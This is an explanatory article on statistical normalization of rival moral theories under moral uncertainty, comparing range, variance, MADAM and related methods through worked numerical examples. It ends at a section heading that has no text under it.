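# Statistical normalization of rival moral theories under moral uncertainty

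## Why weighing moral theories needs a common scale

Statistical normalization methods put rival moral theories on one scale, so that a person who is unsure which theory is true can weigh them against each other. The user picks a statistic of the values each theory assigns, such as the gap between its best and worst options or the variance across all its options, then rescales the theories so that this statistic is the same for all of them. Economists used the idea earlier to weigh the preferences of different people.

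Such methods are needed because of moral uncertainty. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) opens with the example of Alice, who has £20. She could eat at a pleasant restaurant, or she could pay for four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Even if she knows all of this, she may not know whether she has to give the money away, because she does not know how strong her duties to distant strangers are, and learning more about malaria will not settle that. Catholic theologians debated a version of the question in the seventeenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, the Jansenists held that one should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while the Jesuits were more permissive. The modern debate took off with Ted Lockhart's book *Moral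 Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000).

### Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

The leading proposal handles moral uncertainty the way decision theorists handle ordinary risk, using credences and choiceworthiness. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and a person's credences in rival theories sum to 1. Choiceworthiness is the net strength of the reasons for choosing an option, according to one theory. In this debate, a moral theory is a complete view of how choiceworthy every option is in every situation. Hardly anyone holds such a view; people have piecemeal opinions about issues such as abortion or eating meat. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, acknowledge this but treat complete theories as fundamental. They argue that working out how bad an act is if a single opinion is true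 requires averaging over all the complete theories on which that opinion is true.

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) is the rule of choosing the option with the highest sum, over theories, of credence times choiceworthiness. For an option A and theories numbered 1 to n:

EC(A) = p₁ × CW₁(A) + p₂ × CW₂(A) + … + pₙ × CWₙ(A)

Here pᵢ is the credence in theory i, and CWᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of act A according to that theory. When the facts are uncertain too, each CWᵢ(A) becomes an average over A's possible outcomes.

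MEC requires a theory to specify how much better one option is than another, as well as how the options rank. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* gives the example of donating $5,000 to a malaria charity, donating $4,999, and bombing a school. A ranking puts these in the right order but doesn't show that the two donations are almost equally good and the bombing is far worse than both. Some theories may not provide this information, and they need separate treatment. For example, it is hard to work out from Kant's theory how many lies are as wrong as one murder.

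### Units and constants

The sizes of the gaps in value between options are usually defined using gambles. Suppose that, according to some theory, A is better than B and B is better than C. The gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C if getting B for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between A and C. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a ranking of options and gambles meets a few conditions, such as transitivity, numbers can be assigned to the options that represent every comparison of this kind.

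Those numbers form an interval scale, like temperature. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is half the step from 20 to 40. In Fahrenheit the same steps are 18 and 36 degrees, and the ratio survives. The zero and the size of the degree are conventions. In the same way, anyone may multiply all of a theory's values by a positive number k and add any constant c, and the result represents the very same theory:

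CW′(A) = k × CW(A) + c, with k > 0

It is easy to see what this freedom does to MEC. Give each theory its own kᵢ and cᵢ and compare two options, A and B:

EC′(A) − EC′(B) = the sum over theories of pᵢ × kᵢ × [CWᵢ(A) − CWᵢ(B)]

The constants cᵢ drop out because each adds the same amount to every option and so cannot change which one ranks highest. The kᵢ remain, and each multiplies its theory's credence, so doubling a theory's kᵢ affects the decision exactly as doubling its credence relative to the others would. If all the kᵢ are equal they make no difference, so only their ratios matter, but until someone fixes those ratios, a credence of 1 per cent in a theory has no definite influence on the decision.

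A decision-maker must choose between option X, which creates one person with welfare 10, and option Y, which creates 1,000 people with welfare 1 each. Average utilitarianism is the view that outcomes are better the higher their average welfare, and total utilitarianism is the view that they are better the higher their total welfare. The decision-maker has credence 0.99 in the average view and 0.01 in the total view.

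| | Average view (0.99) | Total view (0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, values at face value | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Y, values at face value | 1 | 1,000 | 10.99 |
| X, total view divided by ten | 10 | 1 | 9.91 |
| Y, total view divided by ten | 1 | 100 | 1.99 |

With the numbers taken at face value, Y has the higher expected value, 10.99 to 10, although the decision-maker is 99 per cent sure of the average view, on which Y is much worse. Dividing the total view's numbers by ten puts X ahead, 9.91 to 1.99. Any divisor above about 1.11 also puts X ahead. Adding a constant does not change the ranking. For example, adding 500 to every value of the average view raises both options' expected values by 495, so Y stays ahead by 0.99.

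Both theories are about welfare, but their numbers are in different units. The average view measures welfare per person, the total view measures total welfare, and neither theory provides a rate for converting one into the other. Using the numbers as they stand assumes that the stakes are equal under both theories in worlds with one inhabitant. Dividing the total view's numbers by ten assumes the same for worlds with ten inhabitants. Nothing in either theory supports choosing one population size over the other.

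How the theories are scaled against each other matters enormously at realistic population sizes. Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?* (2016), considers a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness from its present level, x. Taken at face value, the policy gains 6 billion times x on the total view and loses half of x on the average view. MEC therefore favours the policy unless the decision-maker is more than 99.9999999916 per cent confident in the average view, which Hedden finds crazy. Multiplying the average view's numbers by some huge factor does not help much, because it only changes the population size at which the total view starts to dominate, and any choice of that size looks arbitrary. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that if the adjustment is so large that the two theories agree about worlds of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average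 view determines almost every real decision, even for someone who thinks it very unlikely to be true.

Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord, who studied these population cases in 2017, lean towards accepting such swamping rather than treating it as a mistake. One argument for their position is that on the total view, more depends on population size as populations grow, which isn't true on the average view. This explains why there is a crossover, but not where it occurs.

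### The same problem between people

Economists have faced this problem for much longer. A utility function in economics represents one person's preferences numerically, and like a moral theory it has an arbitrary unit. So two people's utility functions don't give meaning to the claim that one of them prefers coffee to tea twice as strongly as the other prefers beer to vodka. Yet people make such judgements all the time. Anyone who wants public policy to satisfy as much preference as possible has to make them too, because adding up different people's preferences requires a common unit. An old suggestion, the zero-one rule, assigns 0 to each person's worst alternative and 1 to their best. Lockhart's rule applies the same method to moral theories.

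Comparing value across moral theories is mathematically the same problem as comparing utility across people, but with people there is more evidence to go on. Hedden points out that people share a biology. If two patients undergo the same painful procedure, protest equally loudly and show similar brain activity, it seems reasonable to treat them as suffering about equally, whatever their utility functions look like. Moral theories offer no such physical evidence. Andrew Sepielli once suggested that if two theories call for the same degree of blame for an act, perhaps the reasons against that act are equally strong on both. Hedden answers that theories can differ about blame for unrelated reasons. For example, a theory might imply that nobody ever deserves blame because nobody has the required kind of free will, and we couldn't infer from this how bad lying is on that theory.

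### Scepticism about comparison

James Hudson (1989), Edward Gracely (1996), and Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman (2014) hold that value differences can never be compared between theories. John Broome allows that such comparisons might be possible in rare cases, but writes in *Climate Matters* (2012) that "most theories of value will be incomparable in this way".

One reason for this view is that even closely related theories are hard to compare. Prioritarianism is utilitarianism with extra weight on benefits to the worse off. A prioritarian could be described as caring more than a utilitarian about the badly off or less about the well off, and both descriptions fit the same ranking of options. Both theories hold that saving two identical lives is twice as good as saving one, but MacAskill and colleagues show that using this shared judgement to set an exchange rate gives different rates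 for people of different ages. Suppose Annie and Betty are both 16, a drug would give each of them nine more years, and the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. Saving the second girl then adds √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism and 25 − 16 = 9 on utilitarianism, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. If both women are 64 instead, the prioritarian gain is √73 − √64, about 0.54, and the utilitarian gain is still 9, so the exchange rate is roughly 1 to 16.5.

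More generally, if saying that two gaps in value are equal means only that certain gambles are equally good, then a theory's unit is only a matter of notation, and it is meaningless to ask whether it is bigger than another theory's unit. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* likens comparing such units to averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius.

Hard cases show only that some pairs of theories cannot be compared. Other pairs look easy to compare. Two utilitarians who disagree only about whether animals count can surely agree on the value of saving a human being. The argument from gambles would rule out even that comparison, and MacAskill and colleagues take this as a sign that it proves too much. The argument depends on the premise that a theory contains nothing beyond its ranking of options and gambles. Philosophers who compare theories by their content, meaning what each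 one counts as valuable and why, reject this premise. A sceptic who keeps it must call some very natural judgements meaningless. Content helps much less in comparing the average and total views, or utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, and scepticism is most plausible in those cases.

### Why not follow the likeliest theory?

If no common unit exists, MEC is undefined. Hedden takes this as one reason to drop the whole project, and also doubts that any important sense of "ought" depends on a person's moral uncertainty. Gracely, and later Gustafsson and Torpman, recommended My Favourite Theory, a simpler rule on which you act on the theory in which you have most credence. This rule needs no common unit.

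Picking one moral theory and obeying it ignores the stakes on the others, and stakes seem to matter. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, describe a doctor, Susan, with one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. The whole vial would bring Anne to welfare 50 or Charlotte to welfare 100, and the other patient would die. Half a vial each would leave both at 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts in full. If Anne's welfare is worth the same on both views, the expected choiceworthiness of splitting the vial is half of 49 plus half of 98, or 73.5, while giving all of it to either patient scores 50. Splitting looks like the decent thing to do, but it is slightly wrong on both views, so no rule of picking one theory and obeying it could lead Susan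 to split the vial.

What My Favourite Theory recommends also depends on how one counts theories. Under it, someone with credence 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a rival should follow utilitarianism. But if she divides utilitarianism into two slightly different versions with credence 0.3 each, the rival becomes her favourite, though she has learned nothing that bears on the decision. Counting every version as a separate theory doesn't solve the problem. MacAskill and Ord imagine a person with 98 per cent of her credence spread evenly over 98 versions of prioritarianism and 2 per cent in utilitarianism. Her favourite theory is utilitarianism, because each version of prioritarianism has only 1 per cent.

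Another argument draws an analogy between moral uncertainty and ordinary risk. Sophie is sure that she should not eat a person, but unsure whether a chicken is one. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about which abilities make something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different decision rules, she would have to work out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, and it is hard to believe that her choice could depend so much on that distinction.

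Gustafsson has since changed his mind. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022), he argues that the rule can lead a person to make a series of choices that, according to every theory she takes seriously, is worse in expectation than the opposite series. He makes the same objection to other methods that avoid comparing theories, including variance normalization.

### What a normalization might be for

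A person who wants to weigh stakes but cannot find a common unit in the theories themselves has a motive to construct one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three quite different aims she might have in doing so, and do not favor any of them.

A normalization might be a description of how theories in fact compare. On this reading, someone who sets the variances of two theories equal is stating a fact, and anyone who disagrees is mistaken. This is the most ambitious reading, and it is attractive because it would answer the sceptic directly, using only the interval scales that the theories already have. MacAskill and colleagues reject it because a rule based only on the pattern of a theory's numbers leaves no room for one theory to have higher stakes in general than another.

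Normalization might also be a deliberate correction. Suppose there is a true comparison of stakes across theories, and it makes almost every decision momentous according to one theory and trivial according to the rest. That theory would then dominate a person's life even if she had very low credence in it. She might decide to set the true stakes aside and give theories influence in line with her credence in them, an idea called equal say. The analogy is with the "utility monster", an imaginary person with preferences so intense that satisfying them would always outweigh satisfying everyone else's. A fair-minded planner might shrink the monster's utilities before adding them up, while fully accepting that they are as large as the monster reports. The step from people to theories needs some defence, though, because a theory, unlike a person, can't be wronged by being ignored.

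A normalization may instead supply a scale where none exists. In range voting, each voter scores the candidates from, say, 0 to 10, and the highest total wins. The common scale lets the group decide on equal terms, even if one voter's 10 doesn't stand for the same strength of feeling as another's. *Moral Uncertainty* defends variance normalization only in this role, for theories that have interval scales but no true comparison between them. Lockhart's intentions are less clear. He wrote that the best options on rival theories "should be considered equal", which could be a claim about the theories or advice about how to treat them.

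Which objections matter depends on what a method is meant to do. Suppose it yields an exchange rate between two theories that plainly misstates their relative stakes. If the method was meant to describe those stakes, it has failed. Someone who meant to correct the true stakes won't be troubled by the mismatch, but has to explain why the true stakes should not govern the decision. Someone who was filling a gap can reply that there was no gap to fill where the comparison is plain. Or suppose the exchange rate shifts whenever the decision-maker learns of new options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think this counts most clearly against the descriptive reading, since how two theories really compare should be the same in every situation. If someone has built the scale for her own use, the shift doesn't make it false, but she may choose one option today knowing that her new exchange rate will then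 make her wish she had chosen another.

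## How the normalization methods work and where they disagree

All the statistical normalization methods perform the same operation. They divide a theory's values by a number S that measures how far apart those values lie:

CW*(A) = CW(A) / S

MEC then uses the normalized values, CW*, in place of the originals. The methods differ only in the statistic that they use for S.

A theory's unit and zero are arbitrary, so the decision must not depend on them. Multiplying the theory's values by k must therefore multiply S by k, and adding a constant to them must leave S unchanged. The gap between the best and worst options meets both conditions. The variance grows by k² instead, so variance normalization divides by its square root, the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean as well gives a z-score, which statisticians commonly use to compare quantities that have no common unit.

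### Six statistics and their origins

| Method | What S is | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Best value minus worst value | Zero-one rule in economics; Lockhart (2000) |
| Mean-min | Mean minus worst value | Sen (1970) |
| Max-mean | Best value minus mean | Sepielli (2013) |
| Variance | Standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean | MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord |
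| MADAM | Average distance from the median | MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord |
| MD | Average distance between two options, over all pairs | MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord |

Lockhart applied the zero-one rule to the actions available in each choice and called his version the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. He compared it to a democratic election, in which every qualified voter's ballot counts the same however strongly the voter feels.

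*Normative Uncertainty* (MacAskill 2014) describes a choice between three populations for someone who gives the average and total views equal credence. Range normalization handles this choice well.

| | Average view | Total view | Average view, normalized | Total view, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: N people at welfare 100 | 100 | 100N | 1 | 0 |
| B: 10N people at welfare 99 | 99 | 990N | 0.990 | 0.989 |
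| C: 1,000N people at welfare 1 | 1 | 1,000N | 0 | 1 |

B is 99 per cent as good as the best option on both views, so it looks like the natural compromise whatever N is. But no fixed exchange rate between the views makes B win for every N. If one unit on the average view is worth M units on the total view, B wins only when N is between M/890 and 9.8M, with A winning below that range and C above it. Lockhart's rule sets a new exchange rate for each choice, so B scores 0.989 at any population size, while A and C each score 0.5.

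The Borda rule, a voting method that gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, produces a three-way tie here, so a ranking alone would not have been enough. MacAskill and colleagues recommend the rule for theories that only rank options, but reject it for theories with an interval scale because it ignores the sizes of the gaps between options.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that the zero-one rule is the only possible way to compare the strength of different people's preferences. He also thought the rule unfair, and concluded from these two claims that well-being cannot be the same as preference satisfaction. Weintraub argues in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that Hausman's arguments for the first claim fail. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also reject that claim, because other statistics can set a common scale.

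Two of those other statistics come from critics who wanted to show that choosing range was arbitrary. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out in 1970 that one could just as fairly assign 0 to each person's worst alternative and 1 to the sum of that person's utilities over all the alternatives. When everyone has the same number of alternatives, this equalizes the gap between the mean and the worst, because the sum is the mean times the number of alternatives. Sepielli asked in 2013 why one shouldn't equalize the gap between the mean and the best option, which is what a person gains, according to the theory, by taking the best option instead of picking one at random.

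MacAskill defended variance normalization in his thesis, using then-unpublished mathematical results by Cotton-Barratt. He also noted a close competitor, which equalizes the average distance from the median option. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues later named this method MADAM (mean absolute deviation around the median) and added MD, the mean absolute difference. They singled out variance, MADAM and MD because each follows from a natural set of formal assumptions. The main practical difference is that variance squares distances. An option ten units from the centre adds a hundred times as much to the variance as an option one unit away, but only ten times as much to the MADAM statistic.

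Range, max-mean and mean-min have trouble with theories that have no best or worst option. On the total view, for example, adding another happy person always makes a world better, and adding another miserable one always makes it worse. MacAskill and colleagues say an advantage of variance is that it still works for many such theories, provided that the more extreme options have little enough weight in the averages. Suppose option number n has value n and weight 1/2ⁿ. There is no best option, but the mean and variance are both 2. If option n instead has value 1.5ⁿ, with the same weights, the mean is 3 but the variance is infinite, so variance normalization fails. MD and MADAM still give finite answers in this case.

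### Indifferent theories

If a theory rates all options as equally good, S is zero under every method, and dividing by it is impossible. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave such a theory's values as they are. Lockhart's rule treats all the actions as maximally right. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which applies the same statistics to an agent that is unsure which utility function to maximize, leaves constant functions out. All three treatments lead to the same choice, because an indifferent theory adds the same amount to every option. A person with 90 per cent credence in such a theory should therefore choose according to the theories that make up her remaining 10 per cent.

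The theory's influence jumps sharply at this point. If one option is better than the others, however small the margin, the theory gets the same influence as any other theory with the same credence. This sounds odd, but without a common scale a margin can only be small compared with other margins on the same theory, and here there are no others.

### The fixed-sum variant

Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, proposes that each theory's values should add up to the same total, s, across the available options:

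C(A) = c(A) × s / (sum of c over all options)

Here c(A) is the original value and must be zero or higher. The method is modeled on cumulative voting, in which each voter has a fixed number of votes to spread over the candidates. Leicht also appeals to Nick Bostrom's moral parliament, in which a decision-maker's theories are parties that hold seats in proportion to credence. If the total is fixed, only credence determines how many votes a theory has.

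Leicht wants the method to give more influence to theories on which more is at stake. In one example, the choice is between a trillion people at welfare 100 and a hundred people at welfare 101. With s = 100, the total view gives almost all of its 100 points to the larger world, while the average view gives 49.75 to the larger world and 50.25 to the smaller. The larger world therefore wins if the decision-maker's credence in the total view is above about 0.5 per cent.

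This result depends on where zero is. Subtracting 100 from both values on the average view changes nothing on an interval scale, but the values become 0 and 1. The average view then gives all 100 points to the smaller world, and the larger world needs about 50 per cent credence in the total view to win. The other methods avoid this because adding a constant to every value doesn't change the statistics they use. Leicht answers that most theories have a natural zero and that theories with a pure interval scale are rare exceptions. That is plausible for welfare, where zero can mark a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. It is harder to say what zero choiceworthiness means on a theory about duties. Always setting the worst option to zero removes the problem but turns the method into Sen's mean-min rule.

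### A worked example

A small invented case shows how much the choice of statistic can matter. There are six options, and two theories assign them these values:

| | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, a prohibition theory | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| U, an outlier theory | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 |

On P, an option's value depends only on whether it breaks a certain prohibition, and a, c and e break it. On U, most of the options are close in value, but e is extremely good and f extremely bad. All six options count towards the statistics, but the decision-maker now has to choose between a and b. Option a is better by 2 on U, and b is better by 1 on P.

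If her credence in U is q, then a wins when

q × 2/S(U) > (1 − q) × 1/S(P)

Each method supplies its own S for each theory.

| Method | S(P) | S(U) | Credence in U above which a wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 20 | 0.909 |
| Max-mean | 0.5 | 10 | 0.909 |
| Mean-min | 0.5 | 10 | 0.909 |
| MD | 0.5 | 5.89 | 0.855 |
| Variance | 0.5 | 5.80 | 0.853 |
| MADAM | 0.5 | 3.67 | 0.786 |

The MADAM entry for U is the average distance from the median. The median is 0 and the distances are 1, 1, 0, 0, 10 and 10, so the average is 22/6, or 3.67. For variance, the squared distances add up to 202. Dividing by six gives 33.67, and the square root of that is 5.80.

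Suppose the decision-maker has credence 0.88 in U. Under range normalization, a scores 0.88 × 1/20, or 0.044, and b scores −0.044 + 0.12, or 0.076, so she should choose b. Under variance normalization, a scores 0.152 and b scores 0.088, so she should choose a. She should also choose a under MD and MADAM. Max-mean and mean-min agree with range normalization here, but only because the values on each theory are symmetric around their mean.

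The disagreement comes from e and f, although neither is available to choose. Under range normalization, they alone fix the unit for U. Under the other methods all six options contribute, so the two extreme ones have less influence, but still a lot. If e and f were worth 1,000 and −1,000, the required credence in U would be 0.999 under range, 0.998 under variance and MD, and 0.997 under MADAM. For a given share of extreme options, making them more extreme raises S(U) almost in proportion under every method. Moving from range to variance therefore reduces the effect of outliers by a roughly constant factor but doesn't cap it.

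### Four shapes of theory

Sen and Sepielli thought there was no principled way to choose between such statistics. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree, and propose choosing by whether a statistic gives rival theories equal say. A good normalization should prevent a theory from dictating a decision when the decision-maker has almost no credence in it. In their example, someone is 99.9999 per cent sure of utilitarianism and has 0.0001 per cent credence in a near-absolutist view, on which one may lie only to bring about a benefit as great as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If both theories assign the same value to a life, that tiny credence rules out lying to save billions of people.

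The normalization methods can be tested on theories of four shapes. On a Bipolar theory, the options cluster at two levels of value, with little difference inside each cluster. One example is a view on which violating rights is wrong, everything else is permissible, and no violation is much worse than any other. On an Outlier theory, most options are about equally good, but a few are extremely good and a few extremely bad. Utilitarianism with very distant upper and lower limits on value might be an example. On a Top-Heavy theory, most options are near the top and a few are terrible. A Bottom-Heavy theory is the reverse, with most options near the bottom and a few extremely good.

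Their comparison uses diagrams, but the same pattern appears with simple numbers. Suppose each theory assigns values to ten options. The Bipolar theory has five options at 1 and five at 0. The Outlier theory has one at 1, one at −1 and eight at 0. The Top-Heavy theory has nine at 1 and one at 0, and the Bottom-Heavy theory has one at 1 and nine at 0. The table gives the distance between each theory's best and worst options after normalization, as a multiple of the Bipolar theory's distance.

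| Method | Bipolar | Outlier | Top-Heavy | Bottom-Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Max-mean | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.56 |
| Mean-min | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 5 |
| Variance | 1 | 2.24 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| MD | 1 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| MADAM | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Max-mean and mean-min do badly on the last two columns. The Top-Heavy and Bottom-Heavy theories are mirror images, so one would expect differences in value to be equal in size and opposite in sign. But max-mean makes the gap nine times as large on the Top-Heavy theory, because that theory's mean is so close to its best value. Mean-min does the reverse. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject both methods because they see no case for treating rare, extremely good options differently from rare, extremely bad ones.

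Leicht tries to supply such a case, because the fixed-sum variant also favours Bottom-Heavy theories. Leicht argues that a Bottom-Heavy theory strongly supports one option while a Top-Heavy theory mildly supports many, so it seems fair for the Bottom-Heavy theory to have more influence when only one option can win. Leicht adds that this advantage can disappear when the aim is to rank several options. If the option the Bottom-Heavy theory strongly supports is ruled out as too expensive, the theory has almost no points on the other options.

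This seems too generous given Leicht's own numbers. Across four options, the Bottom-Heavy theory gives 1, 1, 1 and 97 points, and the Top-Heavy theory gives 33, 32, 32 and 3. With equal credence in both, the last option wins with an average of 50 against 17 for its nearest rival, even though it is by far the worst on the Top-Heavy theory. Under range normalization, the first and last options tie. Opposition to one terrible option can be as specific as support for one excellent one, but the fixed-sum rule gives it about a third as much weight.

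### Sophie's case

Range normalization treats the mirror-image theories alike. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues object that it gives Bipolar and Outlier theories the same distance between best and worst options, even though a large share of choices involve that whole distance on the Bipolar theory and almost none do on the Outlier theory.

In one example, Sophie has 1 per cent credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99 per cent in a bounded form of utilitarianism, on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to the door, and Sophie can save her family by lying. Under range normalization, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so she should tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001 per cent.

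Suppose Sophie's family has four members and each life counts as one unit. The utilitarian scale runs from minus ten billion to ten billion, so saving the family is worth one five-billionth of its range. On the absolutist theory, the difference between lying and not lying is the whole range. Sophie should therefore refuse to lie unless her credence in absolutism is below about one in five billion. The same thing would happen in almost every decision where the two theories conflict, so a view she considers very unlikely would govern most of her life.

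Variance, MD and MADAM all give the Outlier theory a longer scale than the Bipolar theory, which is the correction Cotton-Barratt and colleagues wanted. Variance and MD produce similar results, while MADAM gives Bipolar theories the least influence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't think intuitions about cases can settle which of the three is best, so they rely on formal arguments about what it means to give theories equal say.

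### Prohibitions that few options break

Sophie's absolutism is Bipolar only if a good share of the options involve lying. If very few do, nearly all options are at the upper level, and the theory is Top-Heavy. In the ten-option table, variance, MD and MADAM all give the Top-Heavy theory a larger gap than the Bipolar one. So the methods that reduce the power of a prohibition that many options violate might increase the power of one that few options violate. The calculation that follows uses only Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' definitions, but does not come from them.

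Take a theory on which every option is at one of two levels, a distance g apart. Let p be the share of options in the smaller class, so p is at most one half. Then:

- The range is g, so setting it to 1 makes the gap 1.
- The average squared distance from the mean is p(1 − p)g². Setting the standard deviation to 1 makes the gap 1/√(p(1 − p)).
- Two options picked at random fall into different classes with probability 2p(1 − p), so the mean absolute difference is 2p(1 − p)g. Setting it to 1 makes the gap 1/(2p(1 − p)).
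- The median is in the larger class, so only a share p of the options differ from it, each by g. Setting the MADAM statistic to 1 makes the gap 1/p.

The gaps under different methods are in different units, so a rival theory helps to compare them. Suppose its values are spread evenly from worst to best, and breaking the prohibition would gain a tenth of that range. The last two columns show how much credence in the prohibition is enough to make obeying it the better choice.

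| Method | Gap, p = 0.5 | Gap, p = 0.01 | Credence needed, p = 0.5 | Credence needed, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Variance | 2 | 10.05 | 14.8% | 3.3% |
| MD | 2 | 50.5 | 13.0% | 0.6% |
| MADAM | 2 | 100 | 16.7% | 0.4% |

Variance, MD and MADAM all give the prohibition less power than range does when half of the options break it, but more when only one in a hundred does. Between those two cases, the gap between permitted and forbidden options grows about fivefold under variance, 25-fold under MD and 50-fold under MADAM, so that less than half of 1 per cent credence is enough for the prohibition to prevail under MADAM. Against this rival theory, variance gives the prohibition more power than range does once fewer than about 9 per cent of options break it. The threshold is about 21 per cent for MD and 25 per cent for MADAM.

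A defender of these methods could say that equal say requires this. If a theory is indifferent between 99 options out of 100, it can only have influence when the remaining option comes up, so it should have a lot of influence then. This reply is reasonable if equal say means equal influence over a lifetime of choices. But many real prohibitions, such as those on murder and torture, rule out few options. For these, the replacements for range give a low-credence theory a near-veto, which is what made range look unacceptable in Sophie's case.

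Her own case is not clearly solved either. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues never work out what she should do under variance, MD or MADAM. Suppose that half of all options involve lying, which is the assumption most favourable to telling the lie. The absolutist gap is then 2 under all three methods, and Sophie should lie only if

0.99 × 4/S(U) > 0.01 × 2

so S(U), the spread of the utilitarian theory's values, must be below 198 lives. If those values were spread evenly between the two limits, S(U) would be about 5.8 billion under variance, 6.7 billion under MD and 5 billion under MADAM. She should still tell the murderer the truth.

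Bounded utilitarianism is supposed to be an Outlier theory, though, with very few options near the limits. Suppose every option either reaches one of the limits, with both equally common, or makes no difference to anyone's life. For Sophie to be permitted to lie, the options at the limits could make up no more than about one in 50 million of the total under MADAM, and one in 100 million under MD. Under variance, which squares the ten billion, the figure is about one in 2.5 quadrillion. Variance is still more permissive than range, under which even a single option at each limit, however little weight it carried, would forbid the lie. But of the three methods that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues put forward, variance, the one they prefer, sets the strictest condition for allowing Sophie to lie to save her family.

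## Two arguments that equal variance gives equal say

Cases like Sophie's don't rule out variance, MD or MADAM, so the argument for variance has to come from the principle of equal say, which holds that theories with equal credence should have equal influence on decisions. Influence could mean several things, and *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defines it in two ways. The first is based on how far a theory is from indifference, and the second on voting power, a concept from the study of elections.

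### The near-absolutist problem

The principle is meant to stop very unlikely theories from settling most choices. The near-absolutist view about lying is one theory that would settle them, if a life has the same value on it as on utilitarianism. For someone with 0.0001 per cent credence in that view, a lie is as bad in expectation as losing a millionth of 10¹⁰⁰ lives, or 10⁹⁴, and no lie could save that many. She could justify a lie that saved eight billion people only if her credence in the view were below about 10⁻⁹⁰.

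Under variance normalization, justifying a lie no longer takes an impossible number of lives, though the number depends heavily on the spread of the utilitarian values. Suppose half of all options involve lying. On the near-absolutist view, the gap in value between lying and not lying is then two standard deviations, however many lives a lie outweighs on that view. If the standard deviation of the utilitarian values is a million lives, Sophie may lie to save three people. If it is 5.8 billion lives, the figure for values spread evenly between her two limits, a lie must save about 11,500 people.

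Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also argue that if a person is very confident in any one theory, a method for handling uncertainty should not generally recommend acts that are very bad according to it. Variance normalization meets a version of this demand. Suppose her credence is 0.99 in one theory and 0.01 in another, and both have a standard deviation of 1. MEC can favour an option that is a full standard deviation worse on the first theory only if it is at least 99 standard deviations better on the second. For two options picked at random, the squared gap on the second theory averages 2, so a gap of 99 or more can occur in at most 2/99² of pairs, or about one in 4,900. This meets the demand only as a general rule, because those rare pairs could include the most important choices of her life.

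### Fairness to theories

Lockhart defended range normalization as "a principle of fair competition among moral theories". In *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, Sepielli (2006) objected that this rule treats theories equally even when more is at stake on one than on another. MacAskill and colleagues credit Sepielli with the further objection that one can be unfair to people but not to theories. The nearest thing to being unfair to Kantianism is giving it less credence than it deserves. If little is at stake on a theory, the calculation should reflect that.

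The force of this objection depends on what normalization is for. MacAskill and colleagues accept it against the claim that a normalization describes how theories really compare. The statistical paper's three authors, two of whom also wrote the book, disagree on this point. But the book applies equal say only to theories that have no true comparison between them. The objection's premise does not hold there, because anyone who says that more is at stake on one theory than on another has already compared their units. Gustafsson makes the same point to explain why the usual complaint that My Favourite Theory ignores stakes is weaker than it looks.

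This reply answers the objection, but it doesn't show that influence should be equal. If no exchange rate between two theories is correct, then a rate that lets utilitarianism settle everything isn't a mistake about how the theories compare. A better defence appeals to the interests of the person who has to decide. If she divides her credence equally between two theories, a rate that lets one of them settle everything would leave the other with no effect on what she does, even though she gives it half her credence. Equal say prevents that, and this defence doesn't assume that anyone owes fairness to a theory.

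The objection is harder to answer for someone who wants to override true comparisons. If the near-absolutist view really weighs a lie as heavily as 10¹⁰⁰ lives, then shrinking that number means choosing options that are worse in expectation. People don't treat ordinary risks this way. An engineer who sees a one-in-a-million chance that a dam will fail does not scale down the number of people living below it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would reply that without some correction, theories with vanishingly small credence determine what we should do. That is a reason to distrust MEC in extreme cases, but equal variance is only one possible response. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023), for example, criticizes MEC on this ground and proposes other ways to combine theories.

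### Distance from indifference

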